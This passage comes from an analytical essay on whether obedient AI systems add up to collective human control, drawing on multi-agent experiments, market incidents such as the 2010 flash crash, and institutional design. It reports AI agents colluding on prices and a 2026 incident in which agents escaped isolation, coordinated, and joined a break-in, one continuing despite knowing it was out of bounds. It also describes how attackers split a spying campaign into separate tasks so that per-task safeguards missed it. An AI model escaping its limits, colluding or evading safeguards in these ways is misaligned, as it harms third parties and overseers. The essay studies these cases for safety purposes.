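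The classification covers whether the emails were honest, not whether the agents served their principals. An unscrupulous principal may have wanted the agent to lie for a better price, while an honest one would object, so we cannot tell whether the lie is a failure of intent alignment without knowing which kind of principal the agent has.

### Sellers that match prices

Collusion complicates the argument because the agents cooperate and their principals gain. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

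Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. If this was collusion, banning private messages would not be enough to prevent it. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge the same price. How far the price stayed above cost matters more, but Anthropic does not give that figure for this version of the game. Finding out whether pricing software colludes in real markets would require observing those markets.

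If each agent's owner wanted as much profit as possible, every agent did what its owner intended, and the people who lost were customers with no agent in the game. If the owners wanted only lawful profit, the agents that agreed on minimum prices acted against their owners' intentions, because such agreements are illegal in many countries. Großmann's demand that we define the relevant intention beforehand therefore matters in practice. In either case, the owners did not lose control of anything they cared about, and a competition authority might or might not be able to correct the harm to customers.

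### Following the majority

In other experiments the agents have no task, so the results do not fit any of the three categories. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* studied groups in which every agent runs on the same model and holds one of two opinions. At each step the researchers pick an agent at random, show it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and ask which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no principal and no memory, even of its own previous opinion. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

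A simple formula described nearly all the results. Let m measure the balance of opinion in the group, from 1 if everyone supports opinion A to −1 if everyone supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A is:

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures the model's own bias, which is positive if the bias is toward A.

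If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. When 90% of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only about 6% of the time, so nearly everyone ends up supporting B and the group stays there. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.4, an agent facing the same majority chooses A about 17% of the time, which is enough to shrink the majority until the group returns to A. When β is 2, a group can get stuck on the opinion it likes less only if h is below about 0.27.

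For one Gemma model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a GPT model. But groups of Gemma agents always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, however they started. On another question, where Gemma groups could get stuck, groups running on a Llama model never did. Adding agents whose opinion never changed could also push a group into a new opinion, which the group sometimes kept after those agents had left.

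The paper calls a group misaligned if it settles on the opinion that its members would not have chosen had they started evenly divided. This definition is based on the model's leaning, not on what any human wanted, so a group could count as misaligned merely for preferring dogs. Groups also needed an initial push to become misaligned, because those that began evenly divided went the way their members leaned. Still, the experiment shows that the opinions agents give separately can be a poor guide to what the group will say, which could matter if people relied on such groups for advice.

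Agents seem to conform less when there is a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents went along with the majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the other members, and 16.7% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group. In a comparable 1990 experiment with people, the rate rose from 32% to 58%. AI agents might therefore be harder to sway than people on questions of fact, and easier to sway when they have only a slight preference.

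### Biases that appear through interaction

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied agents that had to agree on a name. In each round, two of 24 agents met and each chose a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings but did not know that they belonged to a larger group. They had no principals, and their only instruction was to earn points for themselves.

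The groups nearly always came to use a single letter, which took only about 15 rounds with most models. Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups chose some more often than others. When the only letters were Q and M, agents with no memories showed no clear preference. One model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which could easily have been chance. Yet with every model, groups settled on one of the two letters more often than the other.

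The preference appeared in how agents responded to earlier outcomes. After failing to match their partner with M and then with Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting this had produced a small overall preference for M, and each successful match on M then made M more likely in later meetings.

So the agents were individually unbiased only when their memories were empty. Each agent already tended to favour M after certain experiences, which helps explain the group's bias, but the test for individual bias did not include those experiences. A more thorough test of a single agent could have revealed the tendency. This suggests that some group failures are really failures to test individuals in enough situations. Testing every possible history would be easy when agents choose between two letters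 and meet only a few times, but agents in ordinary use have far too many possible histories to test them all.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with word pairs more sensitive to bias, such as "his" and "her". Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference the agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. Agents on two models settled on "her" and agents on two others settled on "his", although agents on all four started with almost the same preferences.

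The size of the group also mattered. Individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In general, small groups could settle on either word, while large ones nearly always reached the same result. For some pairs of words, two agents were enough to make the result certain, and for others it took about 10,000. Flint and colleagues reached the larger numbers by recording how a model responds to every possible memory and then simulating the agents from those records. The behavior of a large group may therefore be predictable, but a trial with two dozen agents could give the wrong answer.

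## Observations of deployed automated systems

People have for years used automated systems to compete in real markets, and some of the results surprised everyone involved. Such a case is relevant to the inference from obedient AI to human control only if each system did what its owner asked. The best-documented cases involve programs much simpler than current AI. These programs follow a rule their owner chose and have no information about the owner's goals, so they are obedient in a narrower sense than an intent-aligned AI.

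### Two booksellers

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that had gone out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were asking $1.7 million and about $2.2 million for new ones. As Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, both sellers had left their prices to a program. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by:

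0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

An increase of 26.8% a round doubles a price in about three rounds. Ten rounds multiply it by almost 11, enough to raise $2.2 million to the $23.7 million that the second seller was asking on 18 April. If the two programs had started at $135, they would have reached $23.7 million in only about seven weeks.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. The first probably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut everyone else. The second had excellent customer ratings and may not have had the book. If so, it would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order, and would have needed a price high enough to cover that.

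If a rival's price had stayed at $100, the first program would have set its own price at $99.83 and the second at $127.06, and neither would have changed its price again. The price climbs only if the two factors multiply to more than 1, so a seller who tested one program alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

This case clearly shows two rules that work separately but fail together, but it is weaker evidence about intent alignment. Both owners presumably wanted to sell a book, and a competent assistant would have noticed that nobody would pay a million dollars for it. The mistake also did little harm, since 15 used copies were still on sale.

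On 19 April the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second seller's program followed it down to $134.97. The first seller could correct both prices without any authority over the second, because the second seller's program set its price based on the first's. The first seller also had nothing to lose by giving up a $23 million asking price, whereas any of the ten freight brokers would lose customers if it alone restored human review.

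### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, attributes much of the fall to one large sale and the way other trading programs responded to it.

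Prices were already down that day because of the European debt crisis, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined human traders with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

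The rule is weak because high trading volume does not necessarily mean that many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If other traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells about 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared.

Many of the first buyers of the mutual fund's contracts were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely quickly and avoid holding much at any time. They soon held about 3,300 contracts, and from 2:41 they sold about 2,000 of them. The volume rose, so the mutual fund's program sold faster, and the price fell 3% in four minutes. The high-frequency traders then began trading mostly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in about the same time.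 Meanwhile, other traders were buying the cheap contracts and selling the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. The programs paused as intended, and a significant number of the firms then withdrew from the market. Withdrawing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it removed the buyers everyone else was relying on. Some sell orders met only placeholder offers, which firms had posted far from the real price to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Shares changed hands for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000.

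Every program in this account did what its owner set it up to do. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, told senators that the mutual fund's program stayed on "auto-pilot" even as the market fell, but the company had chosen to use it without a price limit. The second crisis is especially relevant to corrigibility. Each firm could stop its own program, but the market got worse because so many did so at once.

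The causes are disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The second figure is weak evidence that the sale was harmless, because a program set to sell 9% of the volume will sell about that share whether or not the market can absorb it.

It later emerged that a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, had been manipulating the same market. In *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the CFTC reports that he admitted using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. These made up 20–29% of the sell orders waiting in the market and contributed to the imbalance that day. However, he cancelled them at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao's program also did what its owner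 wanted, but he wanted to mislead other traders, so honest owners and bad luck don't fully explain the crash.

A more capable AI might have avoided some of this. If it had been told to sell the mutual fund's contracts, it would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed. But more capable AI at the other firms might still have stopped trading, because withdrawing was a reasonable way for the firms to protect their money when they did not know what was happening.

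### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol pricing is a slower example, and the owners had no reason to complain. Software that sets petrol prices with machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. Margins are close to the figure that was missing from Anthropic's laboratory pricing game.

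Stations do not announce that they have bought such software, so the researchers had to infer it. As Clark and Ershov (2023), in their summary *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain, they looked for sudden changes in four habits:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how fast it responded to rivals
- how strongly its price followed the cost of crude oil
- how strongly its price followed the local weather

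A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming available.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead because, for example, a station that expected a good year might be more likely to buy the software and would have earned more anyway. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may subsidise software for reasons unrelated to any one station's prospects. This method would still give the wrong answer if brands that backed the software changed their pricing in some other way at the same time.

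Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and the increase was then almost 40%. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, stations with no rivals should have gained too. In a 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues, the increase was 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, so the pattern is probably more reliable than the exact size.

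Where every station had adopted automated pricing, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €160 an hour until the other matches the cut. It gains an extra €300 if that takes five hours, but only €1 if it takes one minute. Both stations then earn €80 an hour. A station that expects an instant response therefore has little reason to cut its price.

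The programs would then have kept prices high without any agreement between the owners. But the researchers could not see the software's code, or tell whether competing stations had bought the same product. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively. Germany also publishes petrol prices almost as soon as they change, which makes it unusually easy for a program to track rivals' prices, so the effect might be smaller in other markets.

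As in Anthropic's game, the owners gained at their customers' expense. The study is therefore good evidence that obedient systems can jointly produce an outcome that outsiders would like to stop, but not that owners lose control.

### Permissible help to many people at once

AI assistants can also overload an institution by being useful. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that government offices have long relied on the effort of writing to limit how much people send them. Commenting on a proposed regulation or appealing against a decision takes time, so most people don't do it, and the staff can read what arrives. AI removes most of that effort and can produce any number of polite, plausible and different submissions that break no rules, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them.

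The paper describes this as a congestion game, in which people compete for a shared resource and each person's use slows down everyone else. Suppose an office has 10,000 minutes a month for reading comments and 1,000 people send one each, so every comment gets 10 minutes. If one person sends five versions, that person gets nearly 50 minutes. If everyone sends five, each version gets 2 minutes, and the staff spend most of their time reading repetitions. Anyone who went back to sending one comment would get 2 minutes in total instead of 10. The users are worse off than when comments were hard to write, even though every assistant did what its user wanted.

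Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mostly describe a single person sending thousands of comments, which is a weaker example of the fallacy because one obedient AI is enough to cause the problem and the person responsible could stop it. The failure depends on how the parts combine only when many people each send a few more comments. The same could happen to courts, to recruiters whose applicants all apply for ten times as many jobs, or to volunteers who maintain free software and have to read every bug report.

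The paper's evidence is mostly about what could happen. It cites studies showing that language models can write enough submissions to overwhelm a public consultation, but these don't show how often people use them this way. Its main real example of an overloaded office did not require AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections to answer them. This shows how little spare capacity such offices have, but the activists acted together, whereas users of AI assistants could cause the same overload without any plan.

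### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known incident of 2026 involving a group of AI agents is much weaker evidence. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability, and they were supposed to work in isolation. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that they found one another through a shared store of software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in a several-day break-in at another company, Hugging Face.

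These agents did not do what OpenAI intended. Großmann notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called this a "misalignment incident". Großmann also quotes one agent that recognised the attack was out of bounds but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. The incident is therefore not a relevant case.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson concludes that combining safe agents often doesn't produce a safe system. But the agents he discusses may not have been safe individually. Anderson thinks they were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

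The incident is better evidence that misalignment can spread. Agents used methods that others had shared and cited one another's behaviour as a reason to go on. The strength of this effect is uncertain, because agents that were already misbehaving may have cited others only as an excuse. Simon adds that some agents declined to join or challenged the others, and that the investigators warned their automated analysis might overstate how well the group coordinated.

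Anderson also discusses a case that comes closer to passing the test. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then given them to separate Claude agents. The agents did what their principal wanted, and safeguards that examined each task alone missed the campaign. But the hackers stayed in control of the result, so this is a case of misuse of AI rather than of principals losing control.

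### Who could correct the result

At 2:45:28 on the day of the crash, an automatic rule at the exchange stopped trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone finding the program and switching it off. That evening the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from their earlier level, more than 20,000 in total.

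The exchange could stop everyone from trading at once, and it had decided in advance when to do so. No trading firm could have done either alone. Deciding in advance mattered because people could not have worked out what was happening in time. The CFTC had records of every E-Mini trade by the next morning, but the CFTC and SEC did not publish their full explanation until almost five months later. Some firms switched to manual trading during the crash and could trade only some of their usual stocks, because the volume of trades had risen nearly tenfold.

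The exchange had authority only over its own market, so its halt did not apply to individual shares, many of which kept falling while E-Minis recovered. The SEC then worked with the stock exchanges on a rule to pause trading in a share if its price moved beyond a set limit. In December 2010, the CFTC also proposed requiring such controls at every futures exchange.

Petrol prices are harder to correct, even though Germany has a competition authority with power over the whole market. Clark and Ershov write that under competition law in most countries, authorities look for communication between companies, and a station that buys pricing software has not communicated with its rivals or anyone else about prices merely by doing so. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs before stations use them, by simulating a rival's price cut and seeing whether the program punishes it. Authorities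 could also ban specific rules, which is easier with software than with people because the rule is written in the code. There is less pressure to do any of this than there was to act after the crash, when almost every trader wanted a working market back. Station owners are earning more than before, and drivers may not know that they are paying extra.

An overloaded government office can limit how many submissions each person makes, but only if it can tell who sent them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend ways of proving that a submission comes from a real person without revealing who that person is. They worry that offices will instead introduce fees and complicated forms, which would keep out people with little time or money. If an office used AI to sort the submissions, any bias in the AI would affect whose views the staff saw.

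OpenAI owned all of its agents, so it had more authority over them than any exchange has over its traders. But Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another.

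## Conditions under which individual control adds up to collective control

The futures exchange can halt a whole market, which suggests that individual control can add up to collective control under the right arrangements. A defender of the argument from obedient AI has to say what those arrangements are, because the bridging premise assumes they are in place.

### The outcome as a function of everyone's actions

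Let a₁ be what the first AI system does, a₂ what the second does, and so on up to aₙ. The large-scale outcome O depends on all of them:

O = g(a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ)

Here g is whatever turns separate actions into a joint result O, such as a market or a road network. Individual control means that one principal sets a₁, another sets a₂, and so on. A human therefore sets every input, but that alone does not show that humans set O.

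To see why they may not, let each of the ten freight brokers' actions be 1 if the firm's staff review its contracts and 0 if they don't, and let O be the number of firms whose staff do. O is now 0. Any one owner can raise it to 1, but all ten must change to raise it to 10. A principal acting alone can reach only the outcomes that g allows given what everyone else is doing, while a group that chose its actions together could reach any outcome that g allows.

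The owners also have a reason not to make the change separately. The two-firm review dilemma extends to ten firms if each firm's payoff is:

1 + d + 2K/9

where d is 1 if the firm drops its review and 0 if it keeps it, and K is the number of other firms that keep theirs. Each firm gets 3 if all ten keep their reviews and 2 if all ten drop them. But a firm always gains 1 by dropping its own, so the owners end up with 2 each.

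Individual control still matters because it lets people carry out a joint decision. If the owners did agree to bring back the review, each could make their own AI comply, whereas the agreement would have no effect if their AIs ignored them. But people need some other way to reach the decision and hold each other to it.

### Six conditions

Individual control plausibly adds up to collective control when:

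1. Each system's effects on other people are small, or its principal has to take them into account.
2. People can foresee the joint result, or detect it while they can still change it.
3. They have a procedure for deciding together.
4. The decisions bind every system that could undo them.
5. Nobody gains decisively by leaving.
6. Humans keep the power to revise what they decided.

The brokers fail the condition about effects on others because a firm that drops its review takes customers from the other nine, costing them 2/9 each, or 2 in total. If each firm served its own island and no customer could switch, an owner could bring back the review without losing customers, and the ten firms would not need an agreement. This resembles the off-switch models in which agents that would wait for approval when alone also wait when together, provided that the values of their actions simply add up.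 Large effects on others can also be acceptable if the person causing them pays, for example through a charge of 2 for dropping the review. But somebody has to set and collect the charge, so this solution depends on the other conditions.

The brokers would fail the detection condition if all ten AIs copied the same faulty clause from a public template, because each owner would see at most one firm's contracts. If every firm had to file a sample of its contracts in a shared register, an inspector could find the clause. The obedient advisers that some defenders of human control rely on would be most useful here, but they too would need to see other firms' contracts.

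The owners have no procedure for deciding together if they never meet, or if their trade association requires unanimity and one member always objects. Majority voting in the association would give them one. But ten owners who can vote to restore the review can also vote to fix prices, and their customers have no vote. For the procedure to give control to humanity and not just to owners of AI, it must also be accountable to the people its decisions affect.

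A decision that binds only some firms may achieve very little. If six of the ten agree to keep their reviews and the other four don't, the six get about 2.1 each, barely more than the 2 they got without an agreement, while the four outsiders get 3.3. If only five agree, they get 1.9, which is less than they got without an agreement. The condition would hold if the customers' government declared unreviewed contracts void wherever the broker was based. The rule would not have to cover a broker with three customers, because a firm that small could not undo the result.

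Even a rule that covers everyone fails if breaking it pays. With a fine of 0.5, each owner would drop the review, pay the fine and still come out ahead. *Institutional AI* gives a general condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is what the violator gains. With a fine of 2 and a gain of 1, inspectors have to catch at least half of the firms that drop their reviews. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be at least 10. Moving abroad to escape the rule must also be unprofitable.

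The owners could easily lose the power to revise by accident. They might instruct their AIs to enforce the new rule permanently, with no way to amend it. Or the firms might go without reviewers for so long that nobody remembers how to do the job, and a vote to restore the review would change nothing. The condition would hold if the rule lapsed every three years unless the owners renewed it, and if each firm kept a few trained reviewers.

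### Which conditions are necessary

People can control large joint effects through common rules, so effects on others need not be small. But when they are small, people have fewer matters to decide together. If nobody's AI affected anyone else, individual control would be nearly all the control people could want, and the other conditions would hardly matter.

Where effects are large, people need to be able to detect the result, decide together what to do, make their decision binding on the systems that matter, and revise it later. People who cannot learn that something is wrong have no reason to act. Those who learn it but cannot decide together are in the same position as the brokers. The systems that matter are those large enough to undo what the others do if the rules don't cover them. If people cannot revise their decision, they control the outcome only once. Foresight helps, but people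 don't need it if they can detect and reverse the result in time.

The condition about leaving is necessary if people enforce the rule with penalties, because a violation is still profitable when the penalty is smaller than the gain. The condition matters less if violations are impossible, as they would be if every port's computers rejected unreviewed contracts, although firms might still leave for other ports.

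Firms that compete year after year might keep their reviews even without a procedure, for fear that the others would retaliate if they stopped. This could produce a good outcome, but it wouldn't give the owners a way to change the practice together if, for example, they later wanted an outside auditor to do the reviews for the whole trade.

If all six conditions hold and every AI obeys, the people who take part in the procedure can steer the outcome, as long as they can act as fast as it changes. These conditions do not guarantee that they will choose well. Humanity is in control only if the procedure also represents people broadly, a demanding requirement that can be easy to overlook when people speak of "deciding together".

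Conditions like these nearly restate what collective control means, so it is no surprise that they suffice. They are still useful because people can check them one at a time. For example, it is hard to tell directly whether humans control the freight market, but fairly easy to find out whether it has a regulator, what the regulator can see, and whether any large broker is outside its reach.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

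Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want to prove that a large program is safe without examining every combination of states its parts could be in. One solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour that holds if the assumption is true.

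The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. As *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains, this means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. For two components, the simplest rule is:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ and M₂ together ⟨P⟩

The word "true" means that no assumption is needed. Suppose M₁ issues train tickets, M₂ handles payments, and we want to prove that nobody gets a ticket without paying. One engineer proves that M₁ never issues an unpaid ticket, assuming that M₂ reports a payment only after the money arrives. Another engineer proves that assumption by examining M₂ alone. The property then holds for the whole system, although neither engineer examined the two programs together.

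*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a version of this rule for communicating programs is sound and complete. Soundness means that the rule never certifies a faulty system. Completeness means that if the whole system has the property, some assumption exists that would let an engineer prove it. Completeness is of limited practical help, because its proof uses a full description of M₂ as the assumption, which may be no easier to work with than the original system.

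Safety can therefore compose if engineers specify how the parts affect one another and check that every part meets the specification. This is a constructive answer to Großmann's claim that alignment does not compose. A regulator could similarly inspect each of the ten brokers separately to check that it has a working review. If all ten pass, the market has no unreviewed contracts, and the regulator does not need to study how the ten AIs interact.

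But the simple rule does not allow circular reasoning, so it can't help with the brokers. Suppose each of the ten owners promises, "I will keep my review if the other nine keep theirs." If all ten drop the review, nobody has broken a promise, so the promises together do not guarantee even one review. Some more advanced rules do handle circular promises. They start from a state in which every component behaves properly and prove that none will be the first to stop. That could help owners who still had their reviews, but these ten have already dropped them.

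The analogy with society has other limits. Writing the assumptions is hard even for software. According to the review *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), engineers traditionally had to write them by hand, which greatly restricted the method's use, although programs can now learn some of them. An economy has no complete list of components, and new firms and AI systems join it every day. Unlike a payment program, people also react to the specification by looking for easier ways to satisfy its wording. For example, a broker might have an employee approve a thousand contracts an hour and record them all as reviewed.

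The method also needs a proof about each part, which may be impossible to get for AI agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* proves that no general procedure can predict whether an agent that has unlimited memory and can run any program will ever run a dangerous one. Developers can avoid this problem by restricting what an agent can run, but tests of a general-purpose agent provide evidence about its behaviour rather than proof.

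The most basic difference is that the methods described here prove that a system stays within a set of acceptable behaviours, while collective control depends on what would happen if people changed their minds. An economy that never did anything unacceptable might still be impossible to redirect, so proving that it behaves well would not prove that people control it.

### Reliable groups with unreliable members

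If proofs are out of reach, designers can still arrange a system so that its parts check one another. *Artificial Organisations* (February 2026) describes such an arrangement, a system for writing documents that William Waites of the University of Southampton built out of several AI agents. Three of them do the main work:

- The Composer writes a draft from source documents.
- The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if it makes a claim they don't support.
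- The Critic scores the drafts that pass, from 0 to 100, without seeing the sources. A draft that scores below 85 goes back to the Composer with comments.

The Critic works without sources because someone who knows the evidence may not notice that the draft fails to present it. A human organisation would have to tell its reviewer not to look at the sources, but this software gives the Critic no way to open them, so the restriction holds even if the Critic is careless or disobedient.

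Of 474 writing and curation projects, 327 were completed, 86 failed, and users abandoned nearly all of the rest. The Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 documents, or 52%, contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with complete records, the Critic's score rose by about 25 points on average between the first and last drafts. In one project, the system had to write a literature review from a list of search results that did not contain enough information. The Composer invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. A later draft, which only listed the papers, scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, and this response scored 85.

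That is an encouraging example of structure making honesty the easiest way to succeed. But the study had no control group, so a single agent with the same budget might have done as well. The Critic both guided the revisions and scored them, so the gain may partly reflect drafts tailored to its scoring. The nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents is weak evidence of the quality control Waites infers from it, since deciding by coin toss would produce the same split.

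The paper acknowledges other limits. All the agents ran on one family of models and did one kind of work, and people supervised them throughout. The system also drafted the paper about itself, so the theories of organisation it was reading may have influenced its behaviour. For collective control, the most important limit is that every agent worked for the same user. The design might catch an error the brokers' AIs make, but it gives ten rivals no reason to adopt it.

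### The case for institutional design

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers should study rules for groups of AI agents as carefully as they study individual models. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues point out that agents already share limited resources, such as computing power and public databases, and can exhaust them even if each agent is aligned. They add that humans should have a say in the values behind the rules, even if AI systems can eventually design the rules themselves.

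*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by Petter Törnberg, draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Ostrom distinguished between everyday rules, the rules for making them, and the rules about who has authority. Törnberg wants humans to keep authority over goals and acceptable risks, and to answer to the people affected, while agents decide how to do the work. This is a reasonable way to save human attention, because people can check a few general decisions more easily than millions of small ones.

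Rules written for people may need changes to work on AI agents. An agent can be copied, replaced or renamed, so a bad reputation has little effect on it. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the person or organisation that runs an agent responsible for what it does. He also proposes giving identical groups of agents different rules and comparing the results, which nobody can do with whole human societies. Such experiments could show whether agents keep to their goals, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

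### Tests of contracts and penalties

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison so far. The researchers had six AI models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish choices hurt everyone. They told each model to maximise its own points, and then added different arrangements to the games. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% means everyone was selfish and 100% means everyone cooperated.

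| Arrangement | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see a new partner's past choices | 23–32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Players can sign contracts with payments | 80% |

With contracts, each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did, and the agents then voted on the proposals. This combines a way of deciding together with a penalty for breaking the agreement, and it worked without making the agents less selfish. In a simulated population where more successful models gradually replaced the others, this competition raised cooperation to nearly 100% with repetition, mediation or contracts, and lowered it without them.

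Tewolde and colleagues also prove that under any of these arrangements, with slight qualifications for repeated play and reputation, rational players can reach an outcome that is better for everyone than the selfish one. But the selfish outcome remains an equilibrium. If everyone expects everyone else to reject the contract, nobody gains by accepting it. The experiment also enforced every contract automatically and at no cost, which is hard to do in real societies.

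*Institutional AI* tested enforcement in a simulated market where two AI firms each chose how much of two products to make. Firms colluded by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without any rules, in 44% when the firms had written instructions not to collude, and in 5.6% when a program monitored the market and imposed escalating fines of up to a firm's entire profit for the round.

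Those fines were more than a threat, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The result may also overstate how well the fines worked, because the program detected collusion partly with the same measures of market concentration that the researchers used to count it. The paper acknowledges that the firms might have learned to avoid triggering those measures without ceasing to collude. Two firms are also far easier to monitor than a whole economy.

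Written rules can sometimes be enough. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) found that a detailed rule stopped an AI planner from sending confidential files to an outside organisation, while a short rule only made this less common. Some automatic checks failed because they relied on a label that the planner could change. The planner had no rival that would gain if it obeyed, which may explain why instructions worked better here than in the market.

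Penalties work only if someone can establish that a violation occurred. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated agents that could misreport what they knew for private gain. Checking 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. When inspectors could not recognise a false report, penalties of any size had no effect. This supports treating detection as a necessary condition, although the simulation's design made the result unsurprising. In a related test, real language models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no misreporting to deter.

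Han also found that a capable model could sometimes do without an institution because it could sort the evidence itself. That applies to institutions that organise information, but not to the review dilemma, where a more intelligent broker would understand the dilemma better but would still gain 1 by dropping the review.

The evidence on whether AI agents respond to punishment is mixed. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), ten simulated agents shared a resource, and cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched punishment off. But those agents followed fixed rules and were not language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. People contribute much more when punishment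 is possible, but the language models contributed slightly less.

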